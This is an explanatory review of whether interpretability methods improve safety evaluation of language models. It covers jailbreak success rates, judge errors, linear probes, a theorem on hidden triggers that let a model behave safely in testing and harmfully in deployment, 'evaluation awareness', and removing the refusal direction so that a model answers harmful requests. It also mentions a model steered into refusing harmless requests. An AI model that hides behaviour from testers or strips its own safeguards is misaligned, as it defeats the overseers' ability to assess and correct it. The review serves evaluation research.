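# Do internal interpretability methods improve safety evaluation of language models?

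## Jailbreaks, red-teaming and looking inside a model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Training on vast amounts of text enables it to explain many things its developer doesn't want it to, such as how to commit fraud or make weapons, so developers train it further to refuse such requests. Safety evaluation largely tests how reliably the model refuses, usually by attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed.

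Another approach, called interpretability, tries to understand a model by studying the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. Researchers record these numbers, train small classifiers on them, or change them and see how the output changes. The value of interpretability for safety is less settled than its popularity suggests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption they call largely untested.

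### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Classic refusal training teaches a model to comply fully with acceptable requests and refuse unacceptable ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why OpenAI came to regard this as brittle. Its example is a pair of requests for the same facts about igniting a pyrotechnic material, one in neutral technical language and the other worded a little more pointedly. OpenAI's model o3 answered the neutral request in full and refused the other, because it had been trained to respond to the intent that the wording suggested.

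For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a method that grades the answer. The reward is the product h × s, where h measures how helpful the answer is and s, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well it follows the safety policy. A dangerous answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because h is low. Once a model can give a partial, harmless answer to a dangerous question, testers can no longer conclude that something went wrong just because the model didn't refuse.

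A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give a harmful answer that its developer trained it not to give. Most jailbreaks consist of a harmful request and a *wrapper*, the text that the attacker puts around it, such as a fictional frame or a false claim of authority. *Red-teaming* is testing a model by trying to make it misbehave and examining its outputs. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as any systematic search for vulnerabilities, but with language models this usually means trying prompts.

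### From a harmful request to a success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the parts of a red-teaming run formally. The tester begins with n plainly worded harmful requests, P₁ to Pₙ. A transformation τ turns each request into the prompt that the tester actually sends, for instance by adding a wrapper. The model L returns a response. A *judge* J, which may be a person, a text-matching rule or another language model, then labels the response 1 if it is a harmful answer to the original request and 0 if it is not. The *attack success rate* is the average of those labels:

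ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

If a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests, the attack's success rate is 20 percent. But models usually choose their words partly at random, so a tester can send the same prompt many times and count the request as a success if any response is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a published case with 392 responses per request. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent. The same attack on the same model then succeeds on 1 percent of *attempts* and 98 percent of *requests*, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it measures.

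A recent test of commercial models shows the procedure at full scale. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, compiled 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains covering weapons and cyberattacks. They prepared 1,500 attacks, of which 1,000 were random combinations of known techniques and 500 were assembled by an experienced red-teamer. Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so they tried each attack on 40 goals, kept those that worked on at least half of a domain's goals, repeated the screening on a fresh and larger sample, and ran only the remaining attacks on the full set. Three automated judges scored each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and a response counted as a success only if it passed all three. An attack that succeeded on at least 75 percent of a domain's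 goals counted as a "universal" jailbreak. The team also compared the judges' decisions with human labels on 600 attempts. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failed attacks and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones.

### Activations, layers and probes

Nothing in such a run requires any knowledge of how the model works. To look inside, one needs a rough picture of the machinery. A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so that the state after layer ℓ is

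h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the attention part moves information between tokens and the MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms the vector at each token separately. The vectors that the model computes at each layer and token are its *activations*. They differ from its *weights*, the numbers that training fixed and that stay the same for every input. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each activation vector holds 4,096 numbers, and a twenty-token question passing through the model's 32 layers produces over two and a half million of them.

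*Internal methods* read or alter activations or weights in order to understand or assess a model. The simplest is a *probe*, a small classifier that someone trains to read one property from the activations. A linear probe has the form

s(x) = sigmoid(w · h(x) + b)

Here h(x) is the activation vector for input x at a chosen layer. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h(x), and the dot product w · h(x) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The offset b is added to this sum, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1. The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h(x) lies along it.

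Training such a probe takes labelled examples. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used the 450 prompts of XSTest, a public test set that pairs harmful requests ("How can I kill a person?") with harmless ones containing the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). He ran each prompt through the model, averaged the activations over its last eight tokens, and fitted w and b by logistic regression, which pushes scores towards 1 for harmful prompts and towards 0 for harmless ones, without changing the model. The researcher then checks the resulting *harmfulness score* on prompts not used in the fitting. Training a probe is quick. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live models, reports that training one to separate toxic from non-toxic comments took about four minutes on a laptop.

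A score can be judged by its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In an invented example, a probe gives four harmful requests (the positive cases) scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and five harmless ones 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Pairing every harmful request with every harmless one makes twenty pairs. The requests at 0.95 and 0.80 each score higher than all five harmless ones, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than three. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed.

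AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who wants to act on a score must choose one. With a threshold of 0.5, the invented probe catches three of the four harmful requests and wrongly flags one of the five harmless ones, a *false positive rate* of 20 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches all four but doubles the false positive rate to 40 percent, while the AUROC stays at 0.85.

AUROC does not show how badly a probe can perform at the threshold actually used. Tsatsos's probes, at their default threshold, flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions but 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When he instead set the threshold to catch 90 percent of the harmful prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19 to 34 percent of those in a second test set, whose prompts received lower scores.

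### Reading, altering and access

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so scores that track harmfulness show only that the activations contain information about harmfulness. The model may not use that information when choosing its words. Barez and colleagues therefore treat ordinary probing as correlational, and count it as causal evidence only once someone has tested the probe's direction by altering the model. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see how behaviour responds. The best-known example involves the *refusal direction*, a direction in activation space that makes a model stop refusing when removed and makes it refuse when added. A successful intervention shows that a direction matters, but it doesn't rule out other ways for the model to produce the same behaviour, as Barez and colleagues caution about the refusal direction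 in particular.

Discussions of auditing often conflate interpretability with access to a model's internals. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish *black-box* access, in which an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, from *white-box* access, in which the auditor can also examine the weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals. A gradient measures how a small change in one quantity would alter another. An attacker who can compute gradients can tell which changes to an input make a harmful answer more likely, and so can search for jailbreaks far more efficiently than by guessing. Such an attack requires the weights, but like ordinary red-teaming, it produces only an input and a harmful output, without explaining why the input worked.

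Casper and colleagues list gradient-based attacks and interpretability as separate uses of white-box access, a distinction that is easy to miss when people cite only the paper's title. Auditors may find more failures with access to a model's weights because they can run stronger attacks, which would not be evidence that interpretability helps.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum that any audit needs, arguing that its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The main worry about that argument is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass, and its outputs during the test would not reveal the problem. Barez and colleagues give this as one reason to examine internals.

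### Three questions that look alike

Much of the confusion about internal methods comes from treating a good answer to one question as a good answer to another. Whether a request is harmful, whether a given model will answer it harmfully, and how easily someone can make that model unsafe are separate questions that need different evidence.

| Question | What receives the score | What settles the answer | A behavioural rival |
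|---|---|---|---|
| Is this request harmful? | A request | A content policy or human label | A classifier that reads the request |
| Will this model answer it harmfully? | One input to one model | The response the model gives | A judge that reads the text |
| How easily can someone make this model unsafe? | A whole model | The success or cost of attacks | Red-teaming on the same budget |

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, give a case in which the answers to the top two questions differ. They trained one probe to recognise harmful requests and another to predict harmful responses, and applied both to a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. The request probe gave 0.998 and the response probe 0.069. Both were right, because the request was harmful and the model refused it. The *outcome*, meaning whether a given model produced a harmful answer to a given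 input, depends on both the model and the input.

The invented scores above show how much a probe's AUROC can depend on what it is used to predict. Suppose the model refused three of the four harmful requests and answered only the one that scored 0.35, perhaps because the surrounding prompt disguised it. The probe still has an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting harmful requests. But for predicting which requests get a harmful answer, there is only one positive case, and it outranks three of the eight others, so the AUROC is 0.375, which is worse than chance.

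Timm and colleagues checked how their target models handled the chemical and explosives goals with no attack added. For almost every goal, each model classed the request as harmful and declined to help. Random search still found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $278, but found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' overall robustness therefore showed in the cost of a working attack, not in whether they recognised harm and refused plain requests. A further difficulty with internal scores for whole models is that a study of eight models has only eight cases.

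### When an internal method improves an evaluation

An internal method improves a safety evaluation if it adds something true and useful beyond the best *behavioural baseline*, on the same cases and for the same question. The behavioural baseline is the best available score computed from text alone. For scores, Li and colleagues supply a precise version. Let G be the true labels, L the internal score and B the baseline. The advantage of the internal score is then

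AUROC(L, G) − AUROC(B, G)

with identical items and identical labels in both terms. Without that condition one could set a probe's success at spotting harmful requests beside a judge's success at spotting harmful responses, and the difference would mean nothing.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the labels. On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both classes, Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On the second test set, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model.

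The word "best" makes the definition hard to meet, as *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) illustrates with an example from outside safety. The study used a probe to predict when a language model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat a language-model judge, which scored 0.480, and a classifier of the model's written reasoning, which scored 0.599. It led a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, which scored 0.727, by only 0.033 (95 percent interval −0.074 to +0.141). Comparing the probe with only the two weaker methods would have made its advantage look much larger.

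Some internal methods don't produce a score. An auditor might use one to find a hidden flaw, and the fair comparison is then with an equally skilled auditor who has the same amount of time but no access to the model's internals. Internal methods can also save compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate model as a classifier. That is an excellent reason to use probes for monitoring live traffic, but a probe that only matches a judge gives an evaluator no new information about the model, however little compute it uses.

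## What testing by prompts can and cannot establish

A reported attack success rate depends on the judge as well as on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues put this into a formula. Let α be the true share of prompts that get a harmful answer, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the judge's false positive rate. On average, the tester will then measure

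ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models each answer half of all prompts harmfully, and a judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. If the judge catches 90 percent of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 percent of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 60 percent. If it catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent for the second model, the measured rate is 46 percent. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes a different mix of errors on its answers.

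Judge errors can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. Timm and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 2.3 percent and a miss rate of 23.6 percent for their panel of judges. With those error rates, a true success rate of 50 percent would appear as 39 percent, and a true rate of 1 percent would appear as 3 percent. The panel would therefore make weak models look somewhat more robust than they are and very robust models look less so.

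### How reliable the judges are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of answers that people had labelled. Five of the judges use a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave them all the same one so that differences between those five would come from their procedures. The best judge was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 percent of the 400 answers in the first set, with a false positive rate of 5.8 percent. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, agreed on 88.3 percent.

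The second set contained 330 answers and no outright refusals. The judge from another test suite, JailbreakBench, gives a single overall verdict on each answer, and it was right 85.5 percent of the time. Only 73 of the answers were successful jailbreaks, so labeling every answer a failure would have been right 78 percent of the time. More than a third of the answers that the judge labeled successes were failures.

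The results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) are much worse. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and had people rate the harmfulness of 6,642 of the answers on a five-point scale. They then tested four judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50 percent. HarmBench's classifier was right on only 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to undisguised harmful requests. Another judge's AUROC on the same model ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a better threshold would not have made it accurate.

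One classifier agreed with people 88 percent of the time in one study and 45 percent in another, probably in large part because of how the second study's cases were chosen. Labelling is expensive and most attacks fail, so its researchers labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and left many answers that had already misled one automated judge. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 answers as harmful, or 22 percent (the paper prints its two percentages the wrong way round). The near-chance result therefore describes how judges do on disputed answers, not on everything that a red-teaming run produces.

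Disputed answers matter most when an attack makes many attempts and needs only one success. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that work by repeated sampling, found that almost all the apparent jailbreaks on the 20 hardest requests in its test set were false. The judge had wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of the completions. At that rate, if the errors are independent, 392 attempts at a request that the model never answers harmfully would have a 99.6 percent chance (1 − 0.986³⁹²) of producing at least one false success. For one small model, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a repeated-sampling attack had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful.

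*ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on the same answers, so it sensibly gives results under several judges. But adding judges has limited benefit, because they can share a mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous about the answers to some requests but consistently disagreed with the human raters. In that study, it was simpler and more effective to collect several flagged answers for each request before counting it as broken.

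### What counts as a success

Even if a judge followed its instructions perfectly, someone would still have to decide what those instructions should be. Suppose a model gives a fluent, detailed answer to a dangerous request, but the steps it describes wouldn't work. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were told to count such an answer as harmful because the model had complied.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, use a stricter definition, under which a jailbreak succeeds only if the answer is relevant, correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. They tested how existing judges treat wrong answers on 154 responses in which models appeared to comply but deliberately included errors. All the judges ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

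| Evaluation method | Share of the 154 answers scored as jailbroken |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is | 95.5% |
| JADES | 79.2% |
| A single overall verdict from the language model | 57.8% |
| Wu and colleagues' method, which checks each step by web search | 42.2% |

When the researchers replaced Gemini with GLM-5, their own method's success rate fell to 18.2 percent. The same answers can therefore yield success rates from 18 to 96 percent. At least one of those two rates must be wrong, though the correct rate may not be zero, because nobody checked that each of the 154 answers was wrong.

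In a second test, Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps of ordinary how-to guides from wikiHow so that at least one step came before something it depended on. This changed StrongREJECT's verdict on only 1.5 percent of the guides it had scored as successful answers in their original order. With Wu and colleagues' method, reordering changed 61 percent of verdicts. StrongREJECT's scores evidently depend on how an answer reads and very little on whether anyone could follow it.

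JADES was the most accurate judge in Mu's comparison but flagged four fifths of the deliberately wrong answers. Both results can hold because Mu's human labels and Wu and colleagues' definition measure different things. The choice of definition can also change the results of established benchmarks. Wu and colleagues re-examined answers labelled as successful jailbreaks in four public datasets. Their method rejected between 22 and 51 percent of the answers in three of the datasets and none of the 77 in the fourth. The samples were small, and a rejection shows only that two methods disagree.

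The better definition depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator testing whether refusal training held should count any compliance as a failure, while one measuring how much help a model could give a criminal should consider whether the answer is correct. As Wu and colleagues accept, a model should refuse some requests altogether, such as those for synthesis routes for weapons of mass destruction, and for these a wrong answer is still a failure.

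The requests can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large published comparison of jailbreaks that used 160 supposedly harmful requests. They found that only one of the ten requests in its political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. Seven were borderline and two were fine. Yet the comparison had reported its highest success rate against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, and presented this as evidence that the models failed to follow a stated prohibition.

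None of this makes internal methods automatically better. If the labels used to train or test a probe come from an unreliable judge, or from a definition of harm that doesn't suit the question, the probe's results will have the same fault.

### Finding a flaw and failing to find one

Measurement error matters much less when the aim is to show that a flaw exists. A tester who finds a jailbreak can read the answer, and if it is harmful, that one case is enough, whatever the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red-teaming for this purpose as a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

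Failing to find a harmful answer is much weaker evidence than finding one. If a tester draws m prompts at random and none gets a harmful answer, then the true rate of harmful answers on such prompts is below about 3/m with 95 percent confidence, or about 0.3 percent after a thousand prompts. But this bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, whereas attackers keep the prompts that work and build on them.

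A search can also fail because it stopped too early. In the published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, Llama 2 7B Chat gave a harmful answer to 31 percent of the 160 requests on the first try, with no jailbreak applied. When they sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, 83 percent of the requests got at least one answer judged harmful. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. This is one reason to report the effort an attack requires along with its success.

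Casper and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system that the tester sees only from outside. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter, and their results reflect those guesses. A developer who knows the test in advance can also change how a model behaves on it without fixing the underlying fault.

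### The hidden trigger

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, formalizes this worry with a model that has a hidden switch. The switch is off for most inputs, and the model's outputs then match a safe model's exactly. Certain inputs, called triggers, turn the switch on, and the model behaves differently. Triggers make up at most a share ε of inputs in testing but at least a larger share δ of inputs in deployment.

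Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1, which one can read here as the probability that it is harmful. Let ℓ₀ be the average loss on ordinary inputs, ℓ₁ the average loss on triggers, and L the gap between them. If triggers make up a share p of the inputs in deployment, the risk that the tester wants to know is

R = p × ℓ₁ + (1 − p) × ℓ₀

A passive tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution, looks at the outputs and estimates R. The model is either the safe one or the one with the switch, and the tester doesn't know which. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error in the worse of these two cases is at least

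(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

In the proof, the probability that all m test inputs miss the triggers is at least (1 − ε)^m. When that happens, the safe and unsafe models produce identical evidence, so the tester can only guess between them and will be wrong half the time. The two deployment risks are at least δL apart, so a guess on the wrong side of their midpoint is off by at least δL/2. Because this happens half the time, the average error is at least δL/4, which is the term in the formula.

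Suppose that triggers make up one in a thousand test inputs but a fifth of deployment inputs, and that the model causes harm on every trigger and never otherwise. Then ε = 0.001, δ = 0.2 and L = 1. After 100 tests, the bound is 0.045, so no analysis of the results can guarantee an average error below 4.5 percentage points when the true risk is either zero or 20 percent. After 3,000 tests, the bound falls to 0.0025 because the tester has very probably met a trigger.

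The number of tests needed to meet one follows from the same reasoning. The probability that m tests all miss is (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−mε). To keep it below some tolerated failure probability η, it is enough to have

m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε

For ε = 0.001, this gives 2,996 tests at 95 percent confidence (η = 0.05) and 4,606 at 99 percent. If triggers were ten times rarer, both numbers would be ten times larger.

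A tester can hit a trigger without noticing it, because the judges make errors. In 2,996 tests, the tester should expect about three triggers. A panel with the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured would, on average, catch two of the three harmful answers and also flag about 69 harmless ones. A person could read all 71 flagged answers in an afternoon and find the problem. But someone who looked only at the success rate would see 2.4 percent, about what the judges would report for a perfectly safe model.

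Srivastava extends the argument to testers who choose each prompt based on earlier answers. He places the triggers using a random hash function, so every new prompt has the same small chance ε of hitting one, whatever the tester has learned. The worst-case error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). This bound contains ε where the passive bound has δ, so it is small when triggers are rare. With ε = 0.001, the bound can't exceed 0.00025. As he acknowledges, triggers scattered at random are just as rare in deployment as in testing, so they can't hide a large risk.

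He uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in deployment but hard to find in testing, even for an adaptive tester. An input is a trigger only if it contains the solution to a puzzle that nobody can feasibly solve without a secret key. The deployment environment has the key and the tester doesn't, so every deployment input can be a trigger, while no tester with realistic computing power can find one noticeably better than by guessing. The result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the tester being unable to run the puzzle's easy direction.

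Srivastava says that his theorems rely on worst cases he constructs, and that ordinary trained models may contain no such switch. His everyday examples are also weaker than his theorems. In one, developers hardly test a self-driving car in snow and then sell it to someone in a snowy region, but a tester who thinks of snow can test the car in it. The passive bound describes a serious obstacle only when testers don't know, and can't work out, which inputs matter. Jailbreaks partly fit that description because attackers keep finding kinds of wrapper that no tester had tried, but testers can also learn from the attackers.

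### Would a probe remove the limit?

Srivastava concludes that safeguards beyond black-box testing, including interpretability, are "mathematically necessary" for worst-case assurance. He supports this with a theorem about white-box evaluation, in which a probe uses the model's internals to predict whether the switch is on. The probe detects a share α₁ of triggers and correctly passes a share α₀ of ordinary inputs. Its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

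The evaluator runs the probe on inputs from deployment to estimate how common triggers are there, and corrects the estimate for the probe's known errors. Inputs from testing supply the average losses with the switch on and off. According to the theorem, the evaluator can estimate R to within ε_R, with a failure probability of at most η, given

m ≥ 18/(γ²ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

samples of each kind. The trigger rate ε has vanished from the formula. Srivastava takes this to mean that looking inside the model bypasses the barrier that stops the black-box tester.

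That conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows the probe's error rates, but measuring them would require labelled triggers, and the problem was that nobody knew what the triggers were. It also assumes that the evaluator has samples from deployment, which the passive tester lacked. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the model's internals from the benefit of seeing how people use it.

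A calculation that isn't in the paper separates the two. For a good probe with γ = 0.8, and with ε_R and η both set to 0.05, the theorem requires about 61,700 deployment samples and as many test samples. But an evaluator who has deployment samples could ignore the internals, judge the model's outputs on those samples and take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Srivastava's proof also uses, ln(2/η)/(2ε_R²) samples, or about 740, are enough for this if the judge is perfect. A judge with known error rates and the same quality as the probe, 0.8, would need about 1,150.

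Both numbers are sufficient but may not be the minimum needed. A tighter proof might lower the white-box figure, though it would have to fall a long way to match the other. Under the theorem, the evaluator gets past the barrier by having deployment data, and using the probe raises the requirement.

The probe might be useful in one situation, when an auditor can run it on live traffic but does not have permission to read the answers, for instance because users' conversations are private. Srivastava's method seems to suit this case, since it needs judged answers only from testing. But the proof goes wrong here, because the average loss on triggers has to come from the test samples, where triggers are rare.

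The proof treats the average loss among flagged inputs as if all m test samples had contributed to it. Suppose ε = 0.001 and the probe correctly classifies 90 percent of triggers and 90 percent of ordinary inputs, so γ = 0.8. Of the 61,700 test samples, the probe would flag about 6,200, and only about 56 of those would be triggers.

Srivastava includes a correction meant to remove the effect of the false alarms, but the last line of its proof drops a factor of p. If every trigger led to harm and nothing else did, the true value of ℓ₁ would be 1, but in this example his corrected estimate would settle at about 0.01. Dividing by the share of triggers in the test set repairs the formula, but the number of test samples needed then grows as that share shrinks, which brings back the dependence on ε that the theorem was supposed to remove.

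So Srivastava's limits on passive testing hold, but he hasn't shown that a probe overcomes them. He says his cryptographic and hash-based triggers also defeat defences that look for clusters in activations or telltale patterns in weights, so they would limit white-box inspection too.

### The case for internal access, and the replies

Casper and colleagues make a broader argument for giving auditors access to internals, which doesn't depend on a worst-case theorem. Part of their argument is that an auditor who sees only outputs can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it, and so can't say which of the two would fail under pressure. Prompts that expose failures also reveal little about how to repair the model. Developers can train on the examples the auditor found, but this may leave the underlying fault in place.

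Full access to a model also allows stronger tests. An auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause misbehavior, or change the activations directly until the model misbehaves. Changing the activations makes some failures easier to find, because the auditor doesn't need to find a text that produces them. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether a harmful ability it normally doesn't show comes back. These tests are good reasons to give auditors the weights, but they aren't evidence that interpretability helps.

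Prompts can show that a failure exists, but understanding the model's computation could, in principle, provide evidence that a failure doesn't exist. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user's views. With prompts alone, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the model treated conservatives and liberals alike. It would be better evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, because a model can't tailor its answers to a user's politics if its activations contain no information about them.

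Developers object to wider access mainly because it could expose their secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, favour wider access but accept that this concern is legitimate. Even limited data, such as the probabilities of output words, can help an outsider reconstruct a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that black-box methods become more attractive as companies grow more secretive.

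To reduce the risk, Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that let auditors run analyses without copying the weights, and secure rooms where auditors can work on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues point out that these safeguards take up the time of staff with relevant experience, whom companies may not have to spare. Outside evaluators also get little time with the model. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

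Charnock and colleagues propose that access should increase with the stakes: black-box access for minor updates, partial access to internals for large gains in capability, and full access where a decision to release the model depends on the result. Actual access fell short of this when they wrote. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published the same month, described outsiders' access to model internals as "highly limited".

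Auditors may need other resources more than they need access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used simulated audits to measure how an auditor's performance changed with access, the number of queries, and the size of the classifier that the auditor trains. More queries and a larger auditing classifier mattered more than access for estimating whether small classifiers treated two groups equally, but access to internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false response for the real one.

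Their third task, detecting lies, is the most relevant here because it used large language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the benefit came from access to the hidden layer nearest the output, and access to earlier layers added little. On kinds of lie that the auditor's classifier hadn't seen in training, deeper access didn't always help, but a larger classifier did. None of the tasks measured resistance to jailbreaks, and Goyal and colleagues note that other methods might make better use of the same access. Still, the results count against assuming that an auditor with more access will always judge better.

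The most serious reply is that the tools aren't ready. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and Casper and colleagues themselves call the methods imperfect. As the sycophancy example shows, when a probe fails to find some information, the information may be absent, or the model may store it in a form that the probe can't read. An auditor can rule out the second possibility only by understanding the model far better than anyone now does.

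When testing for jailbreaks, an auditor can't hope to show that a model lacks information about harm, even with a perfect probe. A model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must somehow distinguish between them. The auditor needs to know what happens to that information when a jailbreak prompt surrounds the request.

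## What happens inside a model during a jailbreak

Researchers have studied the internal effects of jailbreaks mostly in open models, because anyone can record and alter their activations. They want to find out why a jailbreak works. The text wrapped around a harmful request may have removed the model's internal signal that the request is harmful, or the signal may still be present but fail to produce a refusal. A success rate can't distinguish these two faults because both lead to the same harmful answer, but developers would probably need to fix them differently.

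### The refusal direction

Most of this work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

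They computed this difference at every layer and at each formatting token that follows the user's text in a chat prompt, which gave many candidate directions. They tested the candidates on separate prompts and picked the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing little else.

To add the direction, they added r to the activations at one layer. To remove it, they scaled r to length 1, written r̂, and subtracted from every activation vector x the part that lies along it:

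x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

An invented example with two numbers per activation shows what removal does. If the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1), then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The component along r̂ is 6.4 for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless average, and removing it leaves (0.16, −0.12) in both cases. The operation erases the average difference between the two kinds of instruction and leaves the part of each activation at right angles to r̂ unchanged.

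Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and typically answered 100 harmless ones. Removing the direction reduced refusals and led to harmful answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, giving as its reason that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also removed the direction permanently by editing the weights. In the largest model of each family, this changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points, so it seemed possible to remove refusal with little effect on the models' other abilities.

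"Single direction" slightly overstates the result. With its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to only 22.6 percent of test requests, against 79.9 percent without that prompt, so something other than the removed direction could evidently still prevent harmful answers. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues of families of directions, each able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much.

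Arditi and colleagues accept that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their method couldn't have told these apart, because their models refused almost every harmful instruction and answered almost every harmless one. The difference between the two averages therefore mixes harmfulness with refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Separating a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal requires cases where the two disagree. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful instructions that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, all in plain words with no jailbreak. They then checked whether the activations for these cases were more like those for harmful instructions the model had refused or those for harmless instructions it had answered.

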